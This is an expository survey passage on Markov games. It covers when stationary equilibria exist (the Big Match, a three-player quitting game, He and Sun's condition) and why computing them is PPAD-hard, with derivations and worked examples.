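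The action sets need not be finite. *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (He and Sun, 2017) credits Fink and Takahashi with proving the theorem for finitely many states and compact action sets, such as prices between 0 and 100, where rewards and transitions vary continuously with the actions. Later papers extended it to countably many states. But the theorem can fail for other infinite action sets. If two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, there is no equilibrium, because a larger number is always available.

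Full observation matters more. Suppose player 1 must press a left or right button twice, and can't tell the first press from the second. If the two presses differ, player 1 pays 1 to player 2. If they agree, player 2 guesses the button without having seen it, and the loser of the guess pays the winner 1. A policy without memory is just a probability $p$ of pressing left. If $q$ is the probability that player 2 guesses right, player 1's expected payoff is

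$$(2q-1)(2p-1)-2p(1-p).$$

This curves upward as a function of $p$, so its maximum is always at 0 or 1. Player 1 therefore does best by pressing the same button every time. Player 2 then guesses that button, which gives player 1 a reason to switch, so no pair of memoryless policies is an equilibrium. If player 2 guesses at random, "always left" and "always right" are both best replies worth 0, but their average is worth −1/2, so player 1's set of best replies is not convex. If player 1 could remember its first press, it would choose that button by a coin toss and then keep pressing it.

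### A continuum of states

Economic models often have a state that can take any value in a range, such as a firm's capital or the stock of fish in a lake. The theorem does not extend to all games with such a state.

To see why, suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and two players each choose left or right. Cut the interval into $2k$ equal strips, and let both players choose left on the odd strips and right on the even ones. Their choices match in every state, however large $k$ is. As the strips get narrower, the natural limit is for each player to choose left half the time in every state. But two players who do this independently match only half the time, so the payoffs jump in the limit. With a stricter notion of limit, the payoffs would be continuous, but this sequence of policies would have no limit. The proof needs both continuous payoffs and the existence of limits. This problem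 does not arise with finitely many states, because the strips cannot keep getting narrower.

One can also search for values instead of policies. Given a guess $v$ at the continuation values, let $P_v(s)$ be the set of Nash equilibrium payoffs of the resulting matrix game in state $s$. A stationary perfect equilibrium corresponds to a $v$ with $v(s) \in P_v(s)$ for every state $s$. However, $P_v(s)$ need not be convex. In the café game, for example, the only equilibrium payoffs for each friend are 10, 1 and 10/11.

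A public coin would fill these gaps, since the friends could toss it to decide which equilibrium to play. Two earlier proofs, which He and Sun recount, show that stationary equilibria exist under standard conditions if the players can observe such a coin in every state. In the limit, the oscillating strips also lead the players to act as though they shared a coin, though the game does not provide one.

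For a long time nobody knew whether the coin was necessary. In 2013 Yehuda Levy published a game meant to have no stationary equilibrium. In 2015 Levy and Andrew McLennan pointed out an error in that example and gave a new one. The new game is discounted, has finitely many players and actions, and has transitions that all have a density with respect to one fixed distribution over the states. So a stationary equilibrium can fail to exist even when the action sets are finite and the transitions are fairly regular.

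He and Sun then found a condition that restores existence. Write $q(s'\mid s,a)$ for the density of the next state. They require it to be a finite sum

$$q(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{j} q_j(s',s,a)\,\rho_j(s'),$$

where each $q_j$ depends only on coarse features of the next state $s'$, and the factors $\rho_j$ do not depend on the past. The coarse features must leave enough of the state's variation unexplained.

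Suppose the state of a market consists of its size and a random cost shock. The size may depend on everything that happened in the previous period, but the shock may depend only on discrete events, such as whether a rival entered, and not on anything finer, such as exact prices. The fine detail of the shock can then serve as the missing public coin. He and Sun show that players can replace any use of an outside coin with choices that depend on this detail, without changing the average continuation values that matter for earlier decisions.

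Their condition covers several special cases that other authors had handled separately, including games with independent noise. They also show that the condition is tight for this method of proof, but a game that violates it may still have a stationary equilibrium.

To compute an equilibrium, a modeller would replace the continuum with a finite grid, and every game on such a grid has a stationary equilibrium. The counterexamples mean that these equilibria need not converge to a stationary equilibrium of the original game as the grid gets finer.

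### The Big Match

With long-run average reward, even games with very few states may not have a stationary equilibrium. The classic example is the Big Match, a zero-sum game that Dean Gillette introduced in 1957.

Each day, player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails, and player 1 predicts the choice. The entries below are player 1's rewards:

| | Player 2 chooses heads | Player 2 chooses tails |
|---|---|---|
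| Player 1 predicts heads | 1, and play continues | 0, and play continues |
| Player 1 predicts tails | 0 on this and every later day | 1 on this and every later day |

Player 2 can limit player 1 to an average of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin every day, because any prediction is then right half the time.

Player 1 cannot guarantee more than 0 with a stationary policy. If it never predicts tails, player 2 can always choose tails, and player 1 gets 0 every day. If it predicts tails with some fixed positive probability each day, player 2 can always choose heads. Sooner or later player 1 predicts tails, is wrong, and gets 0 forever.

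Letting player 1's probability of predicting tails depend on the date doesn't help either. Player 2 can choose heads until the chance that player 1 will ever predict tails in future is below 1%, and tails from then on. Player 1's average payoff is then at most 0.01.

The result is very different if player 1 can remember player 2's choices. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed in 1968 that player 1 can then guarantee an average reward as close to 1/2 as it likes. Player 1 picks a number $N$ and keeps a score $m$, which starts at $N$, rises by 1 each time player 2 chooses heads and falls by 1 each time player 2 chooses tails. Player 1 predicts tails with probability $1/(m+1)^2$. While player 2 is choosing heads, player 1 earns rewards by predicting heads and rarely risks predicting tails. It takes that risk more often as player 2's choices of tails lower the score.

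To see what this guarantees, let $W(m)=\dfrac{m}{2(m+1)}$. If player 2 chooses tails at a score of $m\ge1$, then

$$\frac1{(m+1)^2}\cdot 1+\Big(1-\frac1{(m+1)^2}\Big)W(m-1)=W(m),$$

and if it chooses heads, then

$$\frac1{(m+1)^2}\cdot 0+\Big(1-\frac1{(m+1)^2}\Big)W(m+1)=W(m).$$

So if we value player 1's position at $W(m)$ while play continues, neither of player 2's choices lowers that value on average. At a score of 0, player 1 predicts tails for certain, so the score never goes below 0. If player 1 never predicts tails, player 2 must therefore have chosen tails at most $N$ more times than heads, which gives player 1 a long-run average of at least 1/2, more than any $W(m)$. Player 1 thus gets at least $W(N)=N/(2(N+1))$, which is 0.45 for $N=9$ and 0.495 for $N=99$.

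This also shows that the Big Match has no stationary equilibrium, not even an approximate one. Against any stationary policy of player 2, player 1 can get at least 1/2, and against any stationary policy of player 1, player 2 can hold player 1's payoff to 0.

### Why the proof breaks down

With a discount factor below 1, Shapley's theorem applies to the Big Match. Measured on the scale of a single reward, its value is 1/2 for every $\gamma$, and player 1's optimal policy is to predict tails each day with probability

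$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}.$$

This is 1/11 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 1/101 at $\gamma=0.99$. It tends to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the limiting policy never predicts tails and does not guarantee a positive payoff.

The existence argument fails here because the long-run average reward is not continuous in the players' policies. If player 2 always chooses tails, a player who predicts tails with probability 0.000001 each day eventually does so and gets a long-run average reward of 1, while a player who never predicts tails gets 0. Discounting prevents this jump because an event that is very unlikely to happen soon has little effect on discounted reward.

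Even with discounting, a stationary policy can do badly if the discount factor is slightly wrong. Suppose player 1 uses the policy for $\gamma=0.99$ but its true discount factor is 0.999. Player 2 can then hold player 1 to 1/11 instead of 1/2 by always choosing heads. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, studies players who know their time preferences only approximately. He proves that in every finite zero-sum game, a player has policies that are nearly optimal for all sufficiently similar time preferences at once. These policies may have to depend on history, which is never necessary when a player knows its time preference exactly.

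When players can make choices that cannot be undone, a small change in policy can make the long-run average reward jump. Neyman lists earlier results for irreducible games, in which play can get from any state to any other, whatever the players do. In these games the long-run average varies continuously with the players' stationary policies, and stationary equilibria exist for any number of players. Zero-sum games with perfect information, in which the players never move at the same time, also have optimal stationary policies under average reward, as finite MDPs do.

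### Three players who take turns

When there are more than two players, policies with a clock can succeed where stationary ones fail. An example is the 1997 game by Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze from the previous section, whose only equilibria are cyclic. Three players simultaneously choose whether to continue or quit. While everyone continues, all rewards are 0. As soon as anyone quits, the rewards are fixed forever:

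| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game stays the same if player 1 takes player 2's place, 2 takes 3's and 3 takes 1's. Each player receives 3 if the player just before it in this cycle quits alone, so it would like that to happen.

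The game has no stationary equilibrium. If nobody ever quits, any player can gain by quitting. If only player 1 sometimes quits, player 3 gets 0 but could get 1 by quitting. If only players 1 and 2 sometimes quit, player 2 gets at most 1 by quitting but could get 3 by letting player 1 quit. By symmetry, the same argument applies to any other single player or pair.

That leaves the case in which the players quit with positive probabilities $x$, $y$ and $z$. Quitting is worth $1-z$ to player 1, because it gets 1 unless player 3 quits at the same time. If it never quits, it gets

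$$\frac{3z(1-y)+yz}{y+z-yz}.$$

Quitting is at least as good only if $y\ge z(2+z)/(1+z^2)$, and the right-hand side is larger than $z$. So player 1 is willing to quit only if $y>z$. By symmetry, player 2 needs $z>x$ and player 3 needs $x>y$. These three conditions cannot all hold.

The players can instead take turns. On the first day, player 1 quits with probability 1/2 and the others continue. If the game is still going, player 2 does the same on the second day and player 3 on the third, and then the cycle starts again. Solan, in *Uniform Equilibrium*, checks that this is an equilibrium. The expected rewards $g$ satisfy

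$$g=\tfrac12(1,3,0)+\tfrac14(0,1,3)+\tfrac18(3,0,1)+\tfrac18\,g,$$

so $g=(1,2,1)$. If player 1 continues on the first day, the expected rewards become $(1,1,2)$, because player 2 is now first in the cycle.

| On the first day | Reward if it quits | Reward if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2 | $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot0=\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot3=2$ |
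| Player 3 | $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot1=1$ | $\tfrac12\cdot2+\tfrac12\cdot0=1$ |

Nobody gains by deviating on the first day, and the other days are the same with the players' roles rotated.

The discounted version has a stationary equilibrium, as Fink and Takahashi's theorem guarantees. At $\gamma=0.99$, each player quits with probability just under 1% a day and has an expected payoff of about 0.99 on the scale of a single reward. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this probability falls to 0, and in the limit nobody quits and everyone gets 0. If players who care only about the long run kept to the 1% policy, each would average about 1.33, but a player who alone switched to never quitting would get about 1.5.

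### What is known for average reward

Stationary equilibria may not exist under average reward, so researchers ask whether every finite Markov game has a weaker kind of equilibrium, a uniform $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, for every $\varepsilon>0$. This is a set of policies, possibly dependent on history, from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing policy in any sufficiently long game, or in any discounted game with $\gamma$ close enough to 1. The same policies must work for all these games, so the players don't need to know exactly how long the game will last.

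| Class of game | Result |
|---|---|
| Two players, zero-sum | Yes (Mertens and Neyman, 1981) |
| Two players, general-sum | Yes (Vieille, 2000) |
| Any number of players, perfect information | Yes (Thuijsman and Raghavan, 1997) |
| Three players, absorbing | Yes (Solan, 1999) |
| Three or more players in general | Open |

An absorbing game, such as the Big Match or the quitting game, has only one state that play can leave. Solan describes how the proof for three players first caps each player's reward while play remains in that state, with the cap set at the payoff to which the player's opponents can hold it. The proof then follows the stationary equilibria of the discounted games as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the limiting policies still end the game eventually, they are nearly an equilibrium, and threats of punishment deter the remaining profitable deviations. The hard case, as in the quitting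 game, is when the players stop quitting in the limit. Solan shows that there is then an equilibrium in which the players stay forever under threat of punishment, follow a cycle like the one above, or use some other combination of rare exits.

This method doesn't extend to four players. Solan and Nicolas Vieille constructed a four-player game with no equilibrium of the usual form, in which players stay close to one stationary policy, test each other's behaviour statistically and punish the first to fail. A general existence proof therefore needs other kinds of policy, although the game is not a counterexample to existence.

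Shared randomness makes the problem much easier. Solan and Vieille proved that every finite Markov game, with any number of players, has a uniform correlated equilibrium. The device that recommends actions to the players does not need to observe what they do, and players punish only those who disobey its recommendations.

Without such a device, researchers have made progress one class of games at a time. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (Solan and Vieille, December 2025) settled a large class of absorbing games with any number of players. In these games, the players get nothing until the game is absorbed and a positive reward afterwards.

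The remaining condition concerns the joint actions that keep the game going. Two of these are linked if they differ in only one player's action, and the links divide them into connected groups. A group is "rectangular" if it consists of all combinations of some set of actions for each player, and the theorem applies if no group is rectangular. Suppose the game ends only when two players turn their keys to a vault at the same time. Then "neither turns", "only the first turns" and "only the second turns" form a connected group, which is not rectangular because "both turn" is missing. In general, a group is non-rectangular exactly when it contains a joint action from which two or more players can end the game by changing their actions together, but no smaller subset of them can.

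Given promised future rewards $w$, Solan and Vieille construct an approximate equilibrium for a block of a limited number of steps. The game ends within the block with positive probability, and otherwise the players receive $w$. The proof then works backwards, using the expected rewards from this block as the promised rewards for an earlier one. A finite chain of these blocks gives the policies for the whole game.

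The theorem doesn't cover quitting games, because the only joint action that keeps the game going is for everyone to continue, and a single joint action counts as a rectangle. These games therefore remain among the hardest cases, even though they are the simplest games with irreversible choices. *The APS approach for undiscounted quitting games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Krasikov and colleagues, 2026) characterises some of their approximate equilibrium payoffs, namely those that players can reach when exactly one of them is randomising at any time. It doesn't show that every quitting game has an equilibrium of this form.

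The most recent advance concerns stopping games, which are quitting games whose rewards may also depend on the date and on random public events. In November 2026, Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz proved in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* that every three-player stopping game has an approximate equilibrium. They also proved this for four or more players when enough public randomness always remains to be revealed, as with an endless series of public coin tosses. The players use random events inside the game in place of an outside coin, as in He and Sun's theorem. Simon and colleagues do not know whether the result holds for four or more players without this randomness.

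The general question therefore remains open as of November 2026, even for three players. A negative answer should be taken seriously because, as Simon and colleagues point out, some three-player stopping games in continuous time have no approximate equilibrium, even when the rewards do not change over time. On the web page *open problems*, Neyman offers a meal in any restaurant in the world for an answer either way, with transport included only if the answer is yes.

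## The cost of computing a stationary equilibrium

Every finite discounted Markov game has a stationary Nash equilibrium, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that finds one in every game. Even finding an approximate equilibrium, with a small fixed error, is PPAD-hard in two-player games where the players take turns.

### One state is already hard

In a Markov game with one state, a player's choice affects only its current reward if the others use stationary policies. A stationary equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game played in that state, so a fast method for computing stationary equilibria would also compute Nash equilibria of matrix games quickly.

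With two players, matrix games remain PPAD-complete even if the players accept an error that shrinks as a power of the game's size. A fixed error makes the problem easier. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that if each player has $n$ actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, there is an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium in which each player draws at random from a list of about $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$ actions. Trying all such lists takes $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$ steps, which is quasipolynomial when $\varepsilon$ is fixed. Two-player Markov games are PPAD-hard even at a fixed error, which would be surprising for two-player matrix games given this algorithm.

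### Why the problem is in PPAD

Computing a stationary equilibrium in a Markov game could still have been harder than PPAD. An agent's value is neither convex nor concave in its own stationary policy. In the stop-or-go-on example from the previous section, the average of two optimal policies was worse than either. Jin and colleagues point out that general games with non-convex payoffs belong to a class that researchers suspect is harder than PPAD.

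Deng and colleagues and Jin and colleagues nevertheless proved that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is in PPAD. The usual way to prove such a result is to find a continuous function on the set of joint policies whose fixed points are the equilibria. John Nash used a function of this kind for matrix games, and it extends to Markov games. Let $g_i(s,a)=\max\{0,\,Q_i(s,a)-V_i(s)\}$ be agent $i$'s gain from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ while everyone otherwise follows $\pi$. The function replaces each probability with

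$$\pi_i'(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_i(a\mid s)+g_i(s,a)}{1+\sum_b g_i(s,b)}.$$

Suppose this leaves $\pi$ unchanged. Since $V_i(s)$ is the average of $Q_i(s,a)$ over the actions that agent $i$ uses, at least one of those actions has no gain. The numerator for that action is its old probability, so the denominator must be 1, which means that no action in that state has a gain. No agent can then improve by changing its action in a single state, so $\pi$ is a perfect equilibrium.

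We can look for an approximate fixed point by dividing the set of joint policies into tiny cells and labelling each corner with a direction in which the function moves it. Cells that share a suitably labelled face form paths, and each cell has at most one neighbour before it and one after it, as in the network of arrows that defines PPAD. A path that starts at the edge of the set ends in a cell whose corners together have every label. If the function isn't too steep, it barely moves the corners of that cell, so they are approximate fixed points. This argument places the problem in PPAD, but it doesn't give a fast method because there are exponentially many cells.

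Jin and colleagues base their proof on how an agent's value responds when it changes its policy in only one state. Suppose it chooses between two actions there and plays the second with probability $p$. Let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be the expected discounted rewards that each action brings before play returns to the state, and let $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ be the expected discounts on the value of returning. Then

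$$v(p)=\frac{(1-p)R_0+pR_1}{1-(1-p)\beta_0-p\beta_1}.$$

This is a ratio of two linear functions, so it rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant. Its slope varies by a factor of at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. In the keep-or-send game, if player 2 always keeps and player 1 sends with probability $p$, player 1's value in state 1 is $4(1+8p)/(1+3p)$. This value rises from 4 at $p=0$ to 8 at $p=\tfrac12$ and 9 at $p=1$.

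Jin and colleagues call this property "pseudo-linear", and it lets them use tools designed for linear payoffs. The property can fail when an agent changes its policy in several states at once, so they reduce the problem to games in which each player controls a single state. For perfect equilibria, one can do this by splitting an agent with ten states into ten agents with identical rewards.

### Taking turns does not make it easy

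The hardness of matrix games does not imply that turn-based games are hard. In a turn-based game with one state, only one player has a choice, and that player picks its best action. Turn-based games with a deadline are also easy, because one can work backwards from the last step, choosing the best action for the player who moves at each step.

Jin and colleagues proved that finding a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in turn-based games. The games in their proof have many players, each of whom controls one state and receives non-zero rewards in at most four states. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that, for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$, finding an $\varepsilon$-approximate perfect equilibrium is PPAD-hard in turn-based games with just two players and a discount factor of 1/2.

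With a discount factor of 1/2, a reward ten steps away is worth less than a thousandth of the same reward now. So the difficulty does not come from planning far ahead, as it does in MDPs with discount factors close to 1. The difficulty would disappear if the players' rewards were exactly opposed, since turn-based zero-sum games have polynomial-time algorithms.

### How states act as gates

The proof by Daskalakis and colleagues turns a circuit into a game. Each wire of the circuit carries a number between 0 and 1, represented in the game by the probability that a player chooses action 1 in a particular state. The rewards ensure that these probabilities satisfy the circuit's arithmetic, at least approximately, in every equilibrium.

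Copying a number is the simplest example. Player 1 controls states $x$ and $y$, where it plays action 1 with probabilities $p_x$ and $p_y$. Player 2 controls a helper state $h$. The aim is to force $p_y=p_x$.

- In $h$, player 2 moves to $x$ or to $y$. It earns 1 if player 1 then plays action 1.
- In $y$, action 1 ends the game and gives player 1 nothing. Action 0 leads to $h$, where player 1 earns 1 if player 2 moves to $y$ and loses 1 if player 2 moves to $x$.

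If $p_y$ were larger than $p_x$, player 2 would move to $y$. Player 1 would earn 1 by playing action 0 in $y$, so it would never play action 1, and $p_y$ would be 0. If $p_y$ were smaller than $p_x$, player 2 would move to $x$, player 1 would avoid action 0 in $y$, and $p_y$ would be 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the two probabilities must be equal. Rewards further in the future change these incentives slightly, so the copy is approximate.

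Player 1's probability is the one that leaves the other player indifferent, as with the 5/12 in the keep-or-send game. Player 1 itself has no incentive to copy anything. Small changes to the transitions and rewards give gates that add two numbers, multiply a number by a constant, or test which of two numbers is larger.

If the circuit had no loops, we could compute its numbers one gate at a time. The hard circuits feed outputs back into earlier gates, so the numbers must all be consistent with each other. For example, a gate that computes $1-x$ and feeds the result back into its own input forces $x=\tfrac12$. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a consistent assignment always exists. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2018 that finding one is PPAD-complete even if each gate's output may be off by a small constant.

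Joining the gates is easy if every state has its own player. With fewer players, the rewards can conflict. If a state feeds two gates and one player controls both helper states, that player may need two different rewards for the same action. Daskalakis and colleagues note that five players are enough to avoid this. They reduce the number to two by rewriting the circuit so that all the gates fed by a state use the same reward.

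### Why shared randomness does not help

In a matrix game, a CCE is much easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the probability that the shared device recommends joint action $a$. No player gains by ignoring the device if

$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[r_i(a)-r_i(b,a_{-i})\big]\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every player } i \text{ and action } b.$$

These inequalities are linear in $\sigma$, so a linear programme can find a solution. For the two drivers at the crossing, the programme has four unknown probabilities and four of these inequalities. This doesn't work for Nash equilibria, because $\sigma(a)$ must then be a product of the players' separate probabilities, and products of unknowns are not linear.

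Turn-based Markov games have no simultaneous choices to correlate, and a stationary device cannot link one player's action now with another's later. Their stationary CCEs therefore amount to Nash equilibria, and Daskalakis and colleagues conclude that approximate perfect CCEs are PPAD-hard to find as well. Since turn-based games are a special case of Markov games, finding stationary CCEs is hard in Markov games in general.

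Their result also limits learning. A computer with the full description of a game can simulate as much play as needed, so a method that quickly learned a stationary CCE from experience in every game would also compute one quickly. This obstacle disappears if policies may depend on the step number, because an approximate CCE can then be computed by working backwards from a distant final step.

### When a few states may go wrong

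Under a weaker requirement than perfect equilibrium, no player can gain much on average by changing strategy when the starting state is random. This weaker requirement matters in learning because an agent cannot learn to play well in states it never visits.

Suppose the game has $S$ states, all equally likely as starting points. If the average gain is at most $c/S$, then the gain from any single state is at most $c$, so the equilibrium is still approximately perfect. Daskalakis and colleagues use an error of this size to prove that the weaker problem is PPAD-hard too, but this error shrinks as the number of states grows.

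The argument fails with a fixed average error. In a game with 10,000 states, an average gain of 0.001 means a player could still gain 1 in ten states. Each of those states may belong to a gate that computes the wrong answer, and a few wrong gates could make the whole assignment useless.

To rule this out, Daskalakis and colleagues relied on the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture. Under this conjecture, getting nearly all of a circuit's gates nearly right is as hard as any problem in PPAD. Formally, there are constants $\varepsilon,\delta>0$ such that every PPAD problem converts in polynomial time into the problem of finding values that satisfy all but a fraction $\delta$ of a circuit's gates to within $\varepsilon$.

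The name comes from the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, a classic result about NP. The theorem shows how to rewrite a problem so that, if it has no solution, every assignment breaks at least a fixed fraction of the constraints. A PPAD problem always has a solution, so the PPAD version has to be about how hard it is to find an assignment that breaks few constraints.

The original 2015 conjecture also required the conversion to be quasilinear, meaning the circuit is only slightly longer than the problem it encodes. Daskalakis and colleagues need only polynomial length, so a proof of the original conjecture would also prove their version.

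In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". If the theorem takes the form conjectured in 2015, it removes the assumption, and finding a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard even at a fixed average error. OpenAI revised parts of the release soon afterwards, so anyone relying on this consequence should check the current manuscript. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones by 10 October. The hardness of computing perfect equilibria doesn't depend on the conjecture.

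### An explicit error threshold

Daskalakis and colleagues did not say how small $\varepsilon$ must be, because Rubinstein's theorem about circuits did not specify its constant. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, gave a simpler proof with an explicit number. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and values are on the scale of a single reward, finding an $\varepsilon$-approximate perfect equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every

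$$\varepsilon<\frac{3-2\sqrt2}{288}\approx0.0006.$$

This holds for two players who strictly alternate, with at most two actions in each state and a discount factor of 1/2.

Hansen and Nie start from a different circuit problem, which Deligkas and colleagues introduced in *Pure-Circuit* and proved PPAD-complete. Each wire carries 0, 1 or "undecided", so the game does not have to reproduce exact numbers. A state represents 0 if its owner plays action 1 with probability below about 0.049. It represents 1 if that probability is above about 0.931, and "undecided" if it is in between.

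In a NOT gate, player 1 must choose action 1 when player 2's input state represents 0, and action 0 when it represents 1. Let action 1 lead to a reward of 1/2, after which the game ends. On the scale of a single reward, with $\gamma=\tfrac12$, action 1 is worth 0.125. Let action 0 lead to the input state, where player 1 earns 1 if player 2 plays action 1. If the input is 0, action 0 is worth at most 0.096, even counting all later rewards, so player 1 chooses action 1. If the input is 1, action 0 is worth at least 0.233, so player 1 chooses it.

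An OR gate is similar, except that one action leads at random to one of two input states. With only these gates, the problem would be trivial, because marking every wire "undecided" breaks no rule. The circuit therefore also has PURIFY gates, with one input and two outputs. Both outputs must match a clear input, and at least one must be clear even when the input is undecided. Hansen and Nie build this gate from two states that switch from 0 to 1 at different input levels. An undecided input can be close to at most one of these levels, so at least one output is clear.

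This construction avoids the conflicts between rewards. In the hard circuits, the wires split into two groups so that every gate takes its inputs from one group and sends its outputs to the other. Each player controls one group. When a player chooses action 1 in a wire's state, the other player receives a reward of 1, whichever gate that wire feeds. Each state therefore needs only one reward rule.

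Because CCEs and Nash equilibria coincide in turn-based games, the threshold of 0.0006 applies to perfect stationary CCEs as well.

### Exact equilibria with two, three and four players

Hansen and Nie also proved that finding an exact stationary equilibrium of a two-player turn-based game is in PPAD. Together with the hardness results, this makes the problem PPAD-complete. Membership in PPAD also implies that if all the numbers in such a game are rational, the game has a stationary equilibrium whose probabilities are all rational.

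The equations for an equilibrium multiply unknown probabilities by unknown values, which can make solutions irrational. Hansen and Nie avoid these products by searching for the values alone. In state 1 of the keep-or-send game, player 1 is indifferent between keeping and sending, and player 2 gets 6 if player 1 sends and 4 if it keeps. Player 1 can therefore give player 2 any value from 4 to 6 by mixing, so we only need to check that player 2's proposed value in state 1, 16/3, lies in this range. Player 1's value in state 2 only has to lie between 3 and 7.

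Conditions of this kind involve only sums, fixed multiples, maxima and minima, and finding values that satisfy them is a PPAD problem. A linear programme then finds the probabilities from these values, the same calculation that gave player 2's 5/12 from the state values earlier.

With three players, the player who mixes must use a single set of probabilities to give both other players the right values. Checking each value separately is no longer enough, and the equilibrium can involve irrational numbers. Hansen and Nie construct a family of examples, and the following game has the same structure with simpler rewards. Three players take turns in a circle, and each can stop the game or pass. Whoever stops gets 1, the player who passed to them gets 4, and the third player gets 0. The discount factor is 1/2.

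A player who passes hopes that the next player will stop, since a reward of 4 one step later is worth 2. No player can use a deterministic policy in a stationary equilibrium. If player 1 always stopped, player 3 would always pass to player 1. Player 2 would then stop, since passing would earn nothing, and so player 1 would do better by passing. A similar argument rules out always passing.

So all three players must be indifferent, and it follows that they stop with the same probability $p$. If a player passes, the next player stops with probability $p$. With probability $(1-p)^2$ both other players pass, and the turn returns three steps later, when it is worth 1 again. Passing must be worth the same as stopping:

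$$2p+\tfrac18(1-p)^2=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p^2+14p-7=0.$$

The solution, $p=\sqrt{56}-7\approx0.483$, is the game's only stationary equilibrium, and it is irrational. Problems in PPAD have solutions of finite length, so finding an exact equilibrium with three players is not in PPAD, although finding an approximate one is.

With four players, Hansen and Nie link the exact problem to the square-root-sum problem of deciding whether $\sqrt{a_1}+\dots+\sqrt{a_n}$ is at most $t$, for given whole numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and $t$. A calculator is enough for small cases, such as comparing $\sqrt2+\sqrt{12}+\sqrt{17}$, which is about 9.0014, with 9. But a long sum may lie extremely close to $t$, and nobody has proved that a polynomial number of digits is always enough to tell which is larger.

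In their construction, three players play games whose equilibrium probabilities contain the square roots. The fourth player chooses between a payment that depends on how those games end and a fixed payment that represents $t$. Unless the two are equal, which is easy to check beforehand, the fourth player strictly prefers one, and its choice shows whether the sum of the square roots exceeds $t$. Computing an exact equilibrium would therefore solve the square-root-sum problem. Computing an approximate equilibrium might not, because a player who is almost indifferent can choose either action.

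Exactly how hard the exact problem is with three or more players remains open. Hansen and Nie ask whether it is as hard as any problem in FIXP, a class of problems that involve finding exact fixed points of functions built from ordinary arithmetic. Finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a matrix game with three or more players is already that hard.

### What this means for typical games

PPAD-hardness leaves open the possibility that some method is fast on every game. For example, if P equals NP, every PPAD problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, and Fortnow notes that OpenAI's October results bring nobody closer to settling whether P equals NP. The polynomial-time algorithms for turn-based zero-sum games, which followed in November, are a reason to be somewhat less certain about which problems are hard. But a fast algorithm had long seemed plausible for those games, and one for general-sum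 games would be much more surprising.

The theorems also give little indication of how often hard games arise. The hard games encode large circuits full of loops, and a pricing model or a traffic simulation may not resemble them. Small games are easy in any case. In a turn-based game with two actions per state, a discount factor of 1/2, rewards between −1 and 1, and values on the scale of a single reward, rounding every action probability to three decimal places changes any value by at most 0.002, so one can find a 0.004-approximate equilibrium by trying every combination of rounded probabilities. A game with two states has about a million combinations, but one with 40 states has about $10^{120}$.

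The size of the error matters too. Hansen and Nie's threshold is 0.0006, so their proof does not rule out a fast method that allows an error of 0.01. They regard raising the threshold as an interesting open problem.

Value iteration usually found a stationary equilibrium in the random turn-based games that Greenwald and colleagues tested, but those games had at most five states, so the results give only limited reassurance. Hansen and Nie's proof implies that Lemke's algorithm, a relative of the simplex method, can in principle find an exact equilibrium of any two-player turn-based game. The simplex method is fast on most practical problems even though it takes exponential time in the worst case, and Hansen and Nie ask whether an algorithm based on Lemke's might also work well in practice. Trying it on a particular game carries little risk, because one can quickly check whether the result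 is an equilibrium.

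## Conditions under which equilibria become computable

Stationary equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute in general, even when the agents share randomness. The problem becomes easier if policies can depend on the step number, or if the rewards or transitions have a special structure.

### Policies with a clock

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and values are on the scale of a single reward. Everything that happens after step $H$ is then worth at most $\gamma^H$. Daskalakis and colleagues cut the game off after

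$$H=\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

steps, which is about 46 for a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.01. Since $0.9^{46}\approx0.008$, the agents can play anything after that.

Backward induction finds a CCE of the shortened game. At the last step there is no future to consider, so each state is just a matrix game, and a linear programme finds a CCE of it. The expected payoffs $V_{i,H}(s)$ are what each state is worth with one step left. The method then moves back one step at a time, solving the matrix game with entries

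$$r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{i,h+1}(s')$$

in every state. For a game with 760 states, like Littman's soccer, this takes $46\times760=34{,}960$ small linear programmes.

An agent gains nothing at the last step by ignoring its recommendations. If it cannot gain by ignoring them from step $h+1$ onwards, the CCE condition at step $h$ means it cannot gain from step $h$ onwards either. Earlier recommendations don't help it, because the device draws a fresh joint action at every step. The argument works from every state, so the equilibrium is also perfect, up to the small error from cutting the game off.

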